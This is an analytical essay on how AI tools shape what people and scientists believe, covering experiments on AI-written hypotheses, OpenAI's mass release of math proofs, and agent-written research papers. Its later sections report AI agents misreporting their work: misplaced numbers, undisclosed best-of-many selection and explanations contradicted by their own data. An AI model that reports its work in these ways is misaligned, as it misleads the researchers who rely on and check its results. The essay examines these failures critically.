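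That could explain why an AI source helps on disputed topics, where people are quick to dismiss the other side. One-sided writing alone does not seem to be enough to give an AI source this advantage. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants an article that only praised universal basic income and the other half a balanced one, and the AI label had much the same effect on both. But they did not test whether the label affected supporters and opponents of the policy differently. No experiment described here varied the author, the strength of the arguments and the reader's own position together, so this explanation of the differences is still a plausible guess.

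## How AI assistance changes what researchers believe

Scientists use AI to find papers, suggest hypotheses and write up results, and they read the work of colleagues who do the same. AI can therefore mislead them directly or through their colleagues' work. Unlike most participants in the experiments described so far, scientists check claims as part of their job, which may give them some protection.

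Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that scientists are vulnerable too. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, they describe three illusions that AI tools could create:

- Depth. Researchers may think they understand a subject better than they do.
- Breadth. Researchers may think they are exploring every question worth asking, when they are exploring only those that suit the tools.
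- Objectivity. Researchers may think a tool has no standpoint, although its output reflects its training data and the choices of its makers.

A sleep scientist who uses AI to study magnesium might read a fluent summary of the trials and feel that she understands why their results differ, without being able to explain it to a colleague. She might ask for ideas to test and not notice that all the suggestions involve things that are easy to measure. She might also accept the AI's ranking of the trials as impartial, although it learned from journals that favor positive results.

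Messeri and Crockett argue that AI can create these illusions, but each one is a hypothesis that needs testing. Researchers have since gathered a fair amount of evidence on whether AI narrows the questions that scientists ask, but much less on whether scientists overrate their own understanding or the neutrality of their tools.

### Checking AI against one's own expertise

Evidence from people who are not scientists is mixed on whether AI leads users to overestimate their understanding. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users felt that they had learned less, but access to a chatbot made Shaw and Nave's participants more overconfident. No study described here has tested this directly in scientists by comparing how well they think they understand a finding with how well they can explain it.

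The closest evidence comes from a study reported in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026). In it, 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud as they explored the literature and looked for research questions. Their tools included Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which uses a language model to summarise papers.

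Eleven participants had to keep re-establishing their trust in the tools by checking the output, often against what they already knew. One compared the data points and error bars in a plot with those from her own earlier projects. Another recognised some papers' authors as key figures in her field. Ten participants used AI only for minor tasks and did the core scientific work themselves.

A scientist who knows a field well can notice what a summary leaves out, which gives her a reasonable defence against the illusion of depth. That defence is weaker in a field she doesn't know. When participants did not recognise the authors, they relied more on citation counts, the publication venue and how rigorous the methods looked. Those clues help in judging a paper's quality, but not in judging whether the AI summarised it correctly or missed a better one. Yet Gautam and Choi report that the tools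 seemed particularly valuable for exploring unfamiliar fields, so researchers may rely on AI most where they are least able to check it.

It is unknown how many errors they would miss there. The tasks started from papers close to each participant's own work, and the study did not measure whether participants' judgements were right. People probably also check more carefully when someone is watching. Many participants started their doctorates before AI tools became common and so learned to do research without them, an advantage that new students may lack.

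Jones and colleagues' quiz gives some reason for concern, since true claims had almost no advantage over false ones when people were unsure of their answers. A better test would plant errors in AI summaries from neuroscience and climate science, give the same summaries to scientists from both fields, and count how many errors each group caught.

### How scientists rated AI's hypotheses

In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge ideas within their own expertise. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's background, central puzzle and authors' hypotheses. In one example, the puzzle was why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a group shares the liability, and the authors' hypothesis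 was that group members monitor and pressure one another.

Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Bao and colleagues discarded any background or puzzle that came too close to giving away the authors' answer. They sent each author five AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test it) and likelihood of being true. They also rated how willing they would be to study it in a new paper.

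Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but these characteristics don't show what they thought of AI. Early versions of the invitation drew hostile messages from some recipients and enthusiastic ones from others, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

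Bao and colleagues describe the scientists' ratings for novelty, feasibility, likely truth and willingness to adopt as around the middle of the scale in every field, with willingness skewed towards the low end. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and o3, which are no longer the best available, so newer ones might score higher. The findings about the scientists' own preferences should date less quickly.

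To see what made an idea attractive, the researchers compared each scientist's ratings of her own five hypotheses. If she rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for likely truth, her willingness to study it was 0.31 points higher on average. The corresponding difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues interpret this preference for likely ideas as aversion to risk. The preference may also limit what scientists learn from AI, because confirming an idea that already seems almost certain teaches them little.

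### The preference for familiar ideas

Scientists also preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a program that compares the meaning of two texts. Scientists rated the more similar hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Even among hypotheses with equal ratings, they were more willing to study the more similar ones.

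Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, but this is misleading. Its coefficient of 1.28 describes a difference of one whole unit of similarity, whereas the 0.31 for likely truth describes a single point on a nine-point scale. For a hypothesis that is 0.1 more similar, combining the coefficients gives an increase in willingness of about

0.1 × (1.28 + 3.42 × 0.31 + 2.29 × 0.13 − 3.15 × 0.12) ≈ 0.23 points.

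The first term is the direct preference, and the others are the effects of similarity on ratings of likely truth, feasibility and novelty. The preference therefore exists but is modest.

Scientists may prefer AI hypotheses similar to their own for reasons other than vanity. They have usually tested their own hypotheses already, so they may have good evidence that similar ones are true. They also have the skills and equipment to study them. The scientists in this study rated only AI hypotheses, and they might prefer similar ideas from a colleague too. Researchers could learn more by giving the same AI hypothesis to scientists who favour different answers to the same puzzle.

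Whatever its cause, the preference affects which AI ideas influence scientists. An AI could propose a wide range of hypotheses and still mostly reinforce what each scientist already thinks. A scientist might even treat a hypothesis similar to her own as independent support, although the AI had worked from the background and puzzle in her paper. That would be the same double-counting as in the radiologist example.

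### Field and seniority

Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt AI hypotheses, about 8 per cent more willing than social scientists. Social scientists gave AI hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and likely truth. The comparisons below adjust for how highly each scientist rated the ideas. Seniority here means how often a scientist is cited each year, relative to others in the same field.

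| Field | Willingness to adopt, compared with social science | Most-cited scientists compared with least-cited |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | – | −0.51 points |
| Biology | +0.12 points | −0.06 points |
| Chemistry | +0.16 points | −0.07 points |
| Medicine | +0.23 points | −0.12 points |

Bao and colleagues' estimates suggest that senior scientists are more sceptical than junior ones mainly in social science. In other fields the difference is close to zero, although the paper says that senior scientists are more sceptical in every field. Among the least-cited scientists, the fields did not differ significantly. Seniority had no clear effect on how scientists judged the quality of the ideas, so highly cited social scientists were less willing to use an AI's idea even when they thought it was as good as their junior colleagues did.

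Scientists in biology and medicine also gave more weight to likely truth than social scientists did. Their willingness rose by about 0.33 points for each point of likely truth, compared with 0.27 for social scientists. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. They think AI does worse in social science because the field has many competing interpretations and less consensus to imitate. That is plausible, but social scientists may instead be harsher judges, and the study had no human-written hypotheses for comparison.

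### Whether AI narrows the questions

The models' hypotheses provide some evidence for the illusion of breadth. Models that answer without a separate reasoning step proposed hypotheses that were very similar to one another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a wider range. But every model proposed fewer null hypotheses than the human authors did. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or difference, such as that magnesium does not improve sleep.

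The instructions probably explain part of this gap, because they called for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and journals prefer positive results. Some puzzles also presuppose an effect. For example, "there is no difference" doesn't really answer the question of why group loans have higher repayment rates. It would be fairer to tell the models that null hypotheses are welcome and see whether the gap remains.

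Bao and colleagues then looked for similar changes in 39 million papers in medicine and social science published from 2010 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the share of papers without any null claim rose sharply. The typical content of papers also moved rapidly away from what it had been in 2010. In medicine, AI use was at first associated with a wider spread of ideas and later with a narrower one.

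The timing fits an effect of AI, and a slow trend would have trouble explaining a sharp rise. But there were many other changes in the same years, including a decline in Covid research, and comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT can't separate their effects from that of AI. The program that detected AI use doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on a paper's title and abstract. It misses scientists who asked a chatbot for a hypothesis and never mentioned it, and it counts papers that study AI without using it as a tool.

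Even if AI caused the change, it may have changed how scientists write more than what they believe. Many of the papers published soon after ChatGPT's release described studies designed before it existed. AI could still have helped write them up, perhaps by putting the positive results first and leaving out null results, which the authors would know about but their readers would not.

In another study, Hao, Evans and colleagues analysed more than 40 million papers from four decades of natural science. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, according to C3S2's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the research. Requarth (2026) reports in *AI won't fix a broken system* that the range of topics under study nevertheless shrank. Most of those four decades came before chatbots, so the finding largely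 concerns older kinds of machine learning. AI may also have spread first in fields with plenty of data, where many people were already working on the same topics. The two studies are not fully independent, since Evans worked on both and both used the same method to detect AI use.

If the narrowing is real, extra papers may add less knowledge than their number suggests. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a field's average squared error on a question is

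B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

where B is a bias that all the studies share, σ² is the variance of one study's random error, ρ is the correlation between the errors of different studies, and n is the number of studies. More studies reduce only the last term. In the simulation, full automation raises n from 3 to 30 but also raises ρ from 0.01 to 0.20. Thirty correlated studies are then worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ≈ 4.4 independent ones, compared with 2.9 before. Ten times as many studies provide about one and a half times as much independent evidence.

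The simulation also includes missing null results. On a score where 1 would be perfect knowledge, a fully automated field reaches 0.76 if it reports all its null results, but only 0.47 if it suppresses them at the rate assumed for AI. Most of that loss would occur even at the lower rate assumed for human scientists, which gives a score of 0.53. These figures all depend on settings that the researchers chose, so they show how narrowing could do harm but don't measure how much it has done.

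### Whether the tools are neutral

Some scientists now ask AI to judge ideas as well as propose them. Bao and colleagues had three AI models rate hypotheses that scientists also rated, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models mostly gave scores slightly above the middle of the scale. When the models compared two hypotheses, which one they ranked higher could depend on the order of the hypotheses or on whether the question said "better" or "worse".

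A scientist who asks only once would not see this instability and might take the answer as impartial. But the result shows only that the tools have biases. For the illusion of objectivity to occur, scientists must also overlook those biases. Nine of Gautam and Choi's 15 participants complained that they could not tell where a tool's information came from or how it chose what was relevant, so they at least did not assume that its choices were neutral.

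### When looking convincing becomes cheap

Scientists who never use AI still have to decide whether to believe papers by people who do. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that this is becoming harder because of what they call persuasion inflation. Producing a convincing paper used to take skill and effort, so looking convincing was some evidence that a paper's claim was true. Now that AI can produce convincing papers easily, it is weaker evidence.

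Bayes' rule shows how this works. Suppose that 30 per cent of the claims in a field are true, and that 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones come with a convincing write-up. The probability that a convincing claim is true is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the false claims look convincing. All these inputs are illustrative.

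| Out of 100 claims | False claims that look convincing: 20% | False claims that look convincing: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| True and convincing | 24 | 24 |
| False and convincing | 14 | 42 |
| Chance that a convincing claim is true | 63% | 36% |

A convincing write-up used to raise the probability that a claim was true from 30 to 63 per cent. Now a convincing write-up raises the probability to only 36 per cent, so a reader who still judges papers by the old standard would be 27 percentage points too confident.

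AI also helps people with true findings write better papers, but here that can't make up for the false claims that look convincing. Even if every true claim looked convincing, the probability that a convincing claim is true would be only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.42), or about 42 per cent. That probability depends mostly on how often false claims look convincing, which is why Kamitani and Shirakawa say that evidence "lives in the denominator". For the same reason, polishing a paper adds no evidence once the data are in, and neither does asking an AI to grade it, unless the AI can check something beyond the paper itself.

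Trying many versions and reporting the best makes the problem worse. In one of Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustrations, a system seems able to produce a million different outputs, so a convincing one looks like a one-in-a-million coincidence unless the claim is true. But the system keeps producing a few typical results, and the real chance of a convincing output for a false claim is 1 in 50. They call the difference phantom evidence. If true claims look convincing 90 per cent of the time, one convincing output would raise a prior of 30 per cent to about 95 per cent. If the researcher picked the best of 20 independent attempts, the chance of a convincing result for a false claim would be

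1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰ ≈ 0.33

and the same output would raise the prior to only about 54 per cent. Scientists chose their best results long before AI, but AI makes 20 attempts almost free.

The reasoning is sound, but how much it matters depends on how often false claims now look convincing, which nobody has measured for real papers. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32 per cent of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. This shows that AI can imitate a research abstract, but not how many false claims reach readers in that form. A paper's polish may also have been a weaker signal of quality than the reasoning implies. It was partly a sign of fluent English or a well-funded laboratory, and readers lose little when that part of the signal disappears.

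Kamitani and Shirakawa propose running the whole analysis where there is nothing to find, to measure how often it still produces a convincing result. For example, some AI systems that reconstruct what a person is seeing from recordings of brain activity can produce a photorealistic image even when the brain data contribute almost nothing, so a realistic picture is weak evidence that the method works. If researchers feed in recordings that contain no relevant signal and still get convincing pictures, they know how much to discount the pictures made from other recordings.

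The calculation applies most directly to readers who have only the write-up. A specialist can rely less on how convincing the paper looks, because she can check the data or notice that an effect is implausibly large. A scientist reading outside her field has fewer ways to check. She may rely on whether the methods look rigorous, as Gautam and Choi's participants did, but an AI can also imitate the appearance of rigor.

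## How research communities accept or reject results reached by AI

A scientist can believe a result on her own, but her field has adopted it only when other people build on it. Before they do, they generally want a check that the result is true, an explanation they can use in their own work, and someone who will answer for it if it is wrong. One person used to supply all three. For example, a mathematician who proved a theorem had checked the proof, could explain it, and had put her name to it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, describes this as one of the most important norms in mathematics. AI can now produce a proof that a computer has checked but that nobody can explain.

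### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, produced by a model it has not released. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2, and the manuscript claims to prove that none has a real part above 7/8. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

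In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that proofs at this level are hard to check without expert review. For the October release, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* therefore offered many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

To use Lean, someone states a theorem precisely in code, then writes a proof in which every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

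A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the proof and read only the statement. The zeta function paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. They think this leaves little room for rigging.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets to type "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly certify that the mistyped theorem is false. This mistake is easy to notice in Fermat's theorem, but far fewer people could notice a similar one in a specialised problem whose statement depends on dozens of definitions.

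On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. A general claim is easier to refute if its formal statement leaves out a condition, so the 78 results that are counterexamples deserve particular care. AGMAI asks companies to provide a separate file for each theorem so that a program can confirm that the proof proves the formal statement, but people still have to read the statement to check that it matches the original problem.

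### Proofs without a machine check

Most of the manuscripts lack this protection. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, about 42 per cent. It had by then removed three papers over a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. These 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the release, but they reflect only errors found in the first four days.

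Errors could also spread from one paper to another. One manuscript addresses whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, a famous problem derived from David Hilbert's 1900 list. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal error, the final result would have about an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) of standing.

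The share of published results that are false also depends on how many problems the model attempted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If the model solved 300 of them and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 2 per cent of the other 3,700, 74 of the 374 apparent solutions, about a fifth, would be false. These figures are invented, but they show why AGMAI wants companies to disclose how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. A Lean proof avoids this problem because a wrong proof fails the check however many attempts came before it.

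### Theorems that people can use but not explain

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many existing results assume something about the zeros of the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues say the new theorem would make many of them unconditional. Four other papers in the release already cite the theorem. But a mathematician who wanted to lower the bound from 7/8 to 3/4 would need to know why the argument works and where it fails.

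In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, an open letter published in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accept that language models can now solve major open problems. Their main complaint is that an AI may do so without giving anyone new ideas. They argue that famous problems have mostly served as landmarks that show how far people's understanding has progressed, and that a solution without new ideas no longer indicates that progress.

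The October manuscripts contain explanations of uneven quality. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, as well as results that others had already proved. AGMAI had recommended that, before releasing anything, companies use their models to rewrite each proof in the usual style and search the literature for related ideas. It also asked for the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result. Leech and colleagues found these for only ten results.

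A theorem can be certain even when its explanation is useless, and mathematicians are starting to treat explanation as a separate job. In late October, 32 of them met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should respond to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving credit to people who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. It also says the field will have to stop valuing the first proof of a result above everything else, particularly when an AI can produce the argument with little work.

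OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results. AGMAI wants companies to pay for such work but not direct it, and wants existing non-profit institutions to choose the projects. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that AGMAI also called the October release the start of a process, because people still need time to fit the work into existing knowledge.

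### Who answers for a proof

In August, OpenAI released ten results, all with Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. It also says that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI would be misleading. In October, OpenAI released more than 70 times as many manuscripts and acknowledged that the level of checking varied and that proofs without a formal version might contain errors.

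OpenAI corrects mistakes and keeps a public record of the changes, which is a form of accountability. But a colleague who asks why a particular step holds needs an answer from someone who understands it, and a company can take responsibility for 722 papers even if none of its employees could give a seminar on most of them.

AGMAI therefore proposes that a mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper yet, AGMAI says the company should deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI put the October papers on GitHub, a commercial site for sharing code, and says it is exploring community-run alternatives. Harvard CMSA adds that authors should understand a paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if it has been checked with Lean or an AI checker.

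### When credit affects belief

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so they depend more on knowing where a result came from. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited its chatbot, Claude, with helping to discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

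This apparent quarrel over credit also affects what other biologists should believe. If Claude drew on the group's findings, its result is not separate evidence for the enzyme system, and treating it as separate would count the same evidence twice, as in the radiologist example.

The group's statement therefore weakens the case that Claude can make such discoveries without specialists, but not the case for taking the enzyme system seriously. Four years of research by specialists is a good reason to do so, possibly a better one than an AI company's announcement. Someone who hears only that the claim is "disputed" might wrongly become more doubtful about the enzymes.

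Sharing findings with Claude does not prove that the findings shaped its result. To find out, someone would have to compare what Claude received, and when, with what it produced. Credit normally serves as a rough record of who knew what and whether two results are independent. An AI that takes in information from many people can make that record less clear, even if nobody intends it to.

Mathematicians have had a similar dispute. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, an academic who works with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it. The answer matters for his career and for judging what the model can do, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

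These disputes could still make later results harder to check. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says some researchers fear they contributed to OpenAI's results by using its tools. They may now talk less openly about their research. Scientists who keep their work from AI companies may also keep it from colleagues who would have found its errors.

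### Papers that agents write from start to finish

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can also run experiments and write complete papers. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes two case studies. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

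The trouble was a lack of scientific progress rather than poor engineering, according to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. The original authors were unusually well qualified to judge because they had already worked on the same question, but they may also have favoured their own approach, as the scientists who rated AI hypotheses tended to do. Two papers are too few to tell how often agents would fail, but they show that an agent can complete every step of a research project and still not persuade an expert.

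Other agent-written papers misreport the work behind them. For *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in physics, chemistry and related fields. An AI judge checked whether each paper matched the agent's code and results, and passed only 21 of the 135. Commentators have tended to call such failures fabrication.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 papers produced by AI agents against the agents' files. Most of the unsupported numbers were misplaced rather than invented. About four in five appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper, for example, reported a result of 0.1000 for one method. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

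Misattributed numbers are harder to catch than invented ones because they do appear in the files. A simple search for the number accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It approved 85 numbers, 78 of which were traceable to the right source. But these were only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. The program can therefore confirm that a number is genuine, but its failure to do so is not evidence of misconduct. Even when a number is traceable, the experiment may have been badly designed.

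The figure of 21 passes is also less reliable than it seems. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different AI judge re-mark 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many. The official judge was GPT-6 Astra, and the agent based on that model did best, passing 11 times out of 15. Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of this, since the second judge, from a rival company, ranked the groups of developers in the same order. Six of the nine agents never passed, so the problem may shrink quickly as agents improve.

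### Right answers with wrong explanations

Scientists reuse explanations as well as results, so an AI can mislead them even when its answer is right. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested this with a simulated particle detector buried in ice. Agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light arrived. Eulig ran the task 28 times, 20 of them with Claude Opus 4.6. In seven runs, an agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with physics its own data contradicted, or with a general claim it had tested in only one or two conditions.

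Three agents independently made the same mistake. They correctly recognised that the earliest light matters, but they measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's duration. This share was higher for electrons at close range, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

| Average share of an event's light | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
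| In the first part of the event, detector 10 metres away | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| In the first part of the event, detector 25 metres away | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Within a billionth of a second of the first light, detector 10 metres away | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The last row shows that muons have the sharper burst. Electrons scored higher on the agents' measure because they produce more light, including a few late arrivals. These make the event longer, so more of the light falls into the first quarter of the event. A physicist who believed the agents' explanation would expect their method to work at 25 metres, where it fails.

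When Eulig put a false claim in the instructions, all five agents that received it rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then defended its preferred measure with three claims that its own tables refuted, so an agent that corrects its user's mistakes may still overlook errors in its own claims.

Eulig caught the over-general claims by testing them in new conditions, which other researchers could also do. Catching the remaining cases required a comparison with a measure already known to work, and nobody has such a measure when a discovery is new. These results come from one simulation and a small number of runs, so they do not show how common such errors are in AI-assisted research.

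In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, mainly chemistry and materials science, and classified the steps that agents took, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief. In 68 per cent of the records, the agent did not use a result it had obtained. In 53 per cent it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief. They conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge the agents produce.

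That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. Agents ignored evidence most often (82 per cent) in tasks with a set procedure, where they performed best, and least often (60 per cent) in tasks that required testing hypotheses, where they did worse. Ignoring a result may be harmless when the next step is the same either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the classifying, and all three are now well behind the best available models.

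Their evidence on reliability is more worrying. In the two hardest areas of chemistry, an agent had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts. For comparison, an agent that succeeds half the time has about a 6 per cent chance of getting four right answers in a row. A chemist who has confirmed one of an agent's answers therefore has little reason to trust the next without checking it.

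### Whether the origin of a result matters

Someone might reply that a result's origin is irrelevant as long as the evidence for it is sound. Mo (2026), in *Position*, explains that this view rests on Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how people discover an idea and how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene had come to him in a dream. Chemists accepted it because of the evidence, and a dream is no more open to inspection than a neural network. Mo also describes a project in which neural networks found patterns that suggested new conjectures about knots, which mathematicians then proved without needing to understand the networks.

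The reply is right about Lean proofs, because the proof contains everything that justifies the theorem. It works less well for experiments, because the strength of the evidence depends partly on how someone got it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models, reported the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned the selection. Once Owen removed selection that the task did not allow, little of the improvement remained. The reported scores were real, but a reader could not judge them without knowing about the other scores.

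Mo accepts Reichenbach's distinction but doubts that scientists can do all the checking it requires. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months while people's capacity to check stays the same, Mo calculates that the gap could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. This estimate isn't very informative, because an agent that can work for longer does not necessarily produce more claims to check, and tools such as Lean increase what people can check.

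The average result in the October manuscripts took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 419 papers whose main result has no formal proof, checking them all would take one person 16 years, and few people are qualified to check any given paper. Experts will have to choose which papers to read. They may choose by how famous the problem is or how polished the writing is, though AI has made polish a weaker guide to whether a result is true. A correct result in an obscure area could go unused for years because nobody has checked it.

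Mo's other objection concerns accountability. People cannot fully explain their own reasoning either, but a scientist has a reputation to lose, her colleagues can question her, and her institution can punish misconduct. An AI agent has no career, and its answers to questions may not reflect how it reached the result. This matters less in mathematics, where a good explanation of a step is useful even if the model found the step in some other way, than in an experiment, where colleagues need to know what happened.

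Accountability has not been a very strong safeguard among human scientists. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36 per cent of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results, although all had authors who could be questioned. Still, accountability gives readers some basis for trust when they cannot check everything themselves. If an AI agent reports that magnesium improves sleep only in people over 60, a sleep researcher will want to know how many other age groups it tried. A scientist who signs the paper has to find out before she can answer, and she risks her reputation if she gets it wrong.

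## Ways of giving AI help that keep the user's judgement engaged

A scientist who puts her name on a paper has a reason to check what an AI told her, but someone who asks a chatbot about magnesium usually doesn't have to justify her conclusion to anyone. If anything prompts her to check, it will probably be the chatbot. Its designers can change when an answer appears, what comes with it, and whether the chatbot answers at all. The aim is for people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

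### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people who might otherwise accept an AI's answer automatically, for example by delaying the answer or making them commit to their own before they see it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on people making decisions about nutrition with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

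Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

Those experiments used short decisions. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested 393 people on a longer task. Participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if lawsuits were dropped. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Some could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o about the documents throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and others not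 at all. Essays gained a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
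| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With only 10 minutes, people who had to start without the chatbot did worst, and many said they could not make good use of it once they had it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone did best. They used the extra 20 minutes to come up with about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start added almost none.

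The advantage of starting alone is less certain than the paper's abstract implies, because no two groups differed significantly in essay score at 30 minutes. Combined, the two groups that started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than the two that started with the chatbot, with a standard error of about 0.4. This difference looks more convincing, but the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

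Late access also made essays less one-sided. When people had 30 minutes, the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4 among those who got the chatbot late and 4.4 among those who never had it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments overall. Eight people had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot. They then added an average of about two arguments for the offer, which also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

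Zhi and colleagues found no case in their testing where the chatbot misreported a document. Their experiment therefore shows how timing affects people's own thinking, but not whether starting alone helps them catch an AI's errors. Participants would have had trouble noticing the effect themselves, since they rated their critical thinking about the same whichever version they had.

### Questions about the AI's plan

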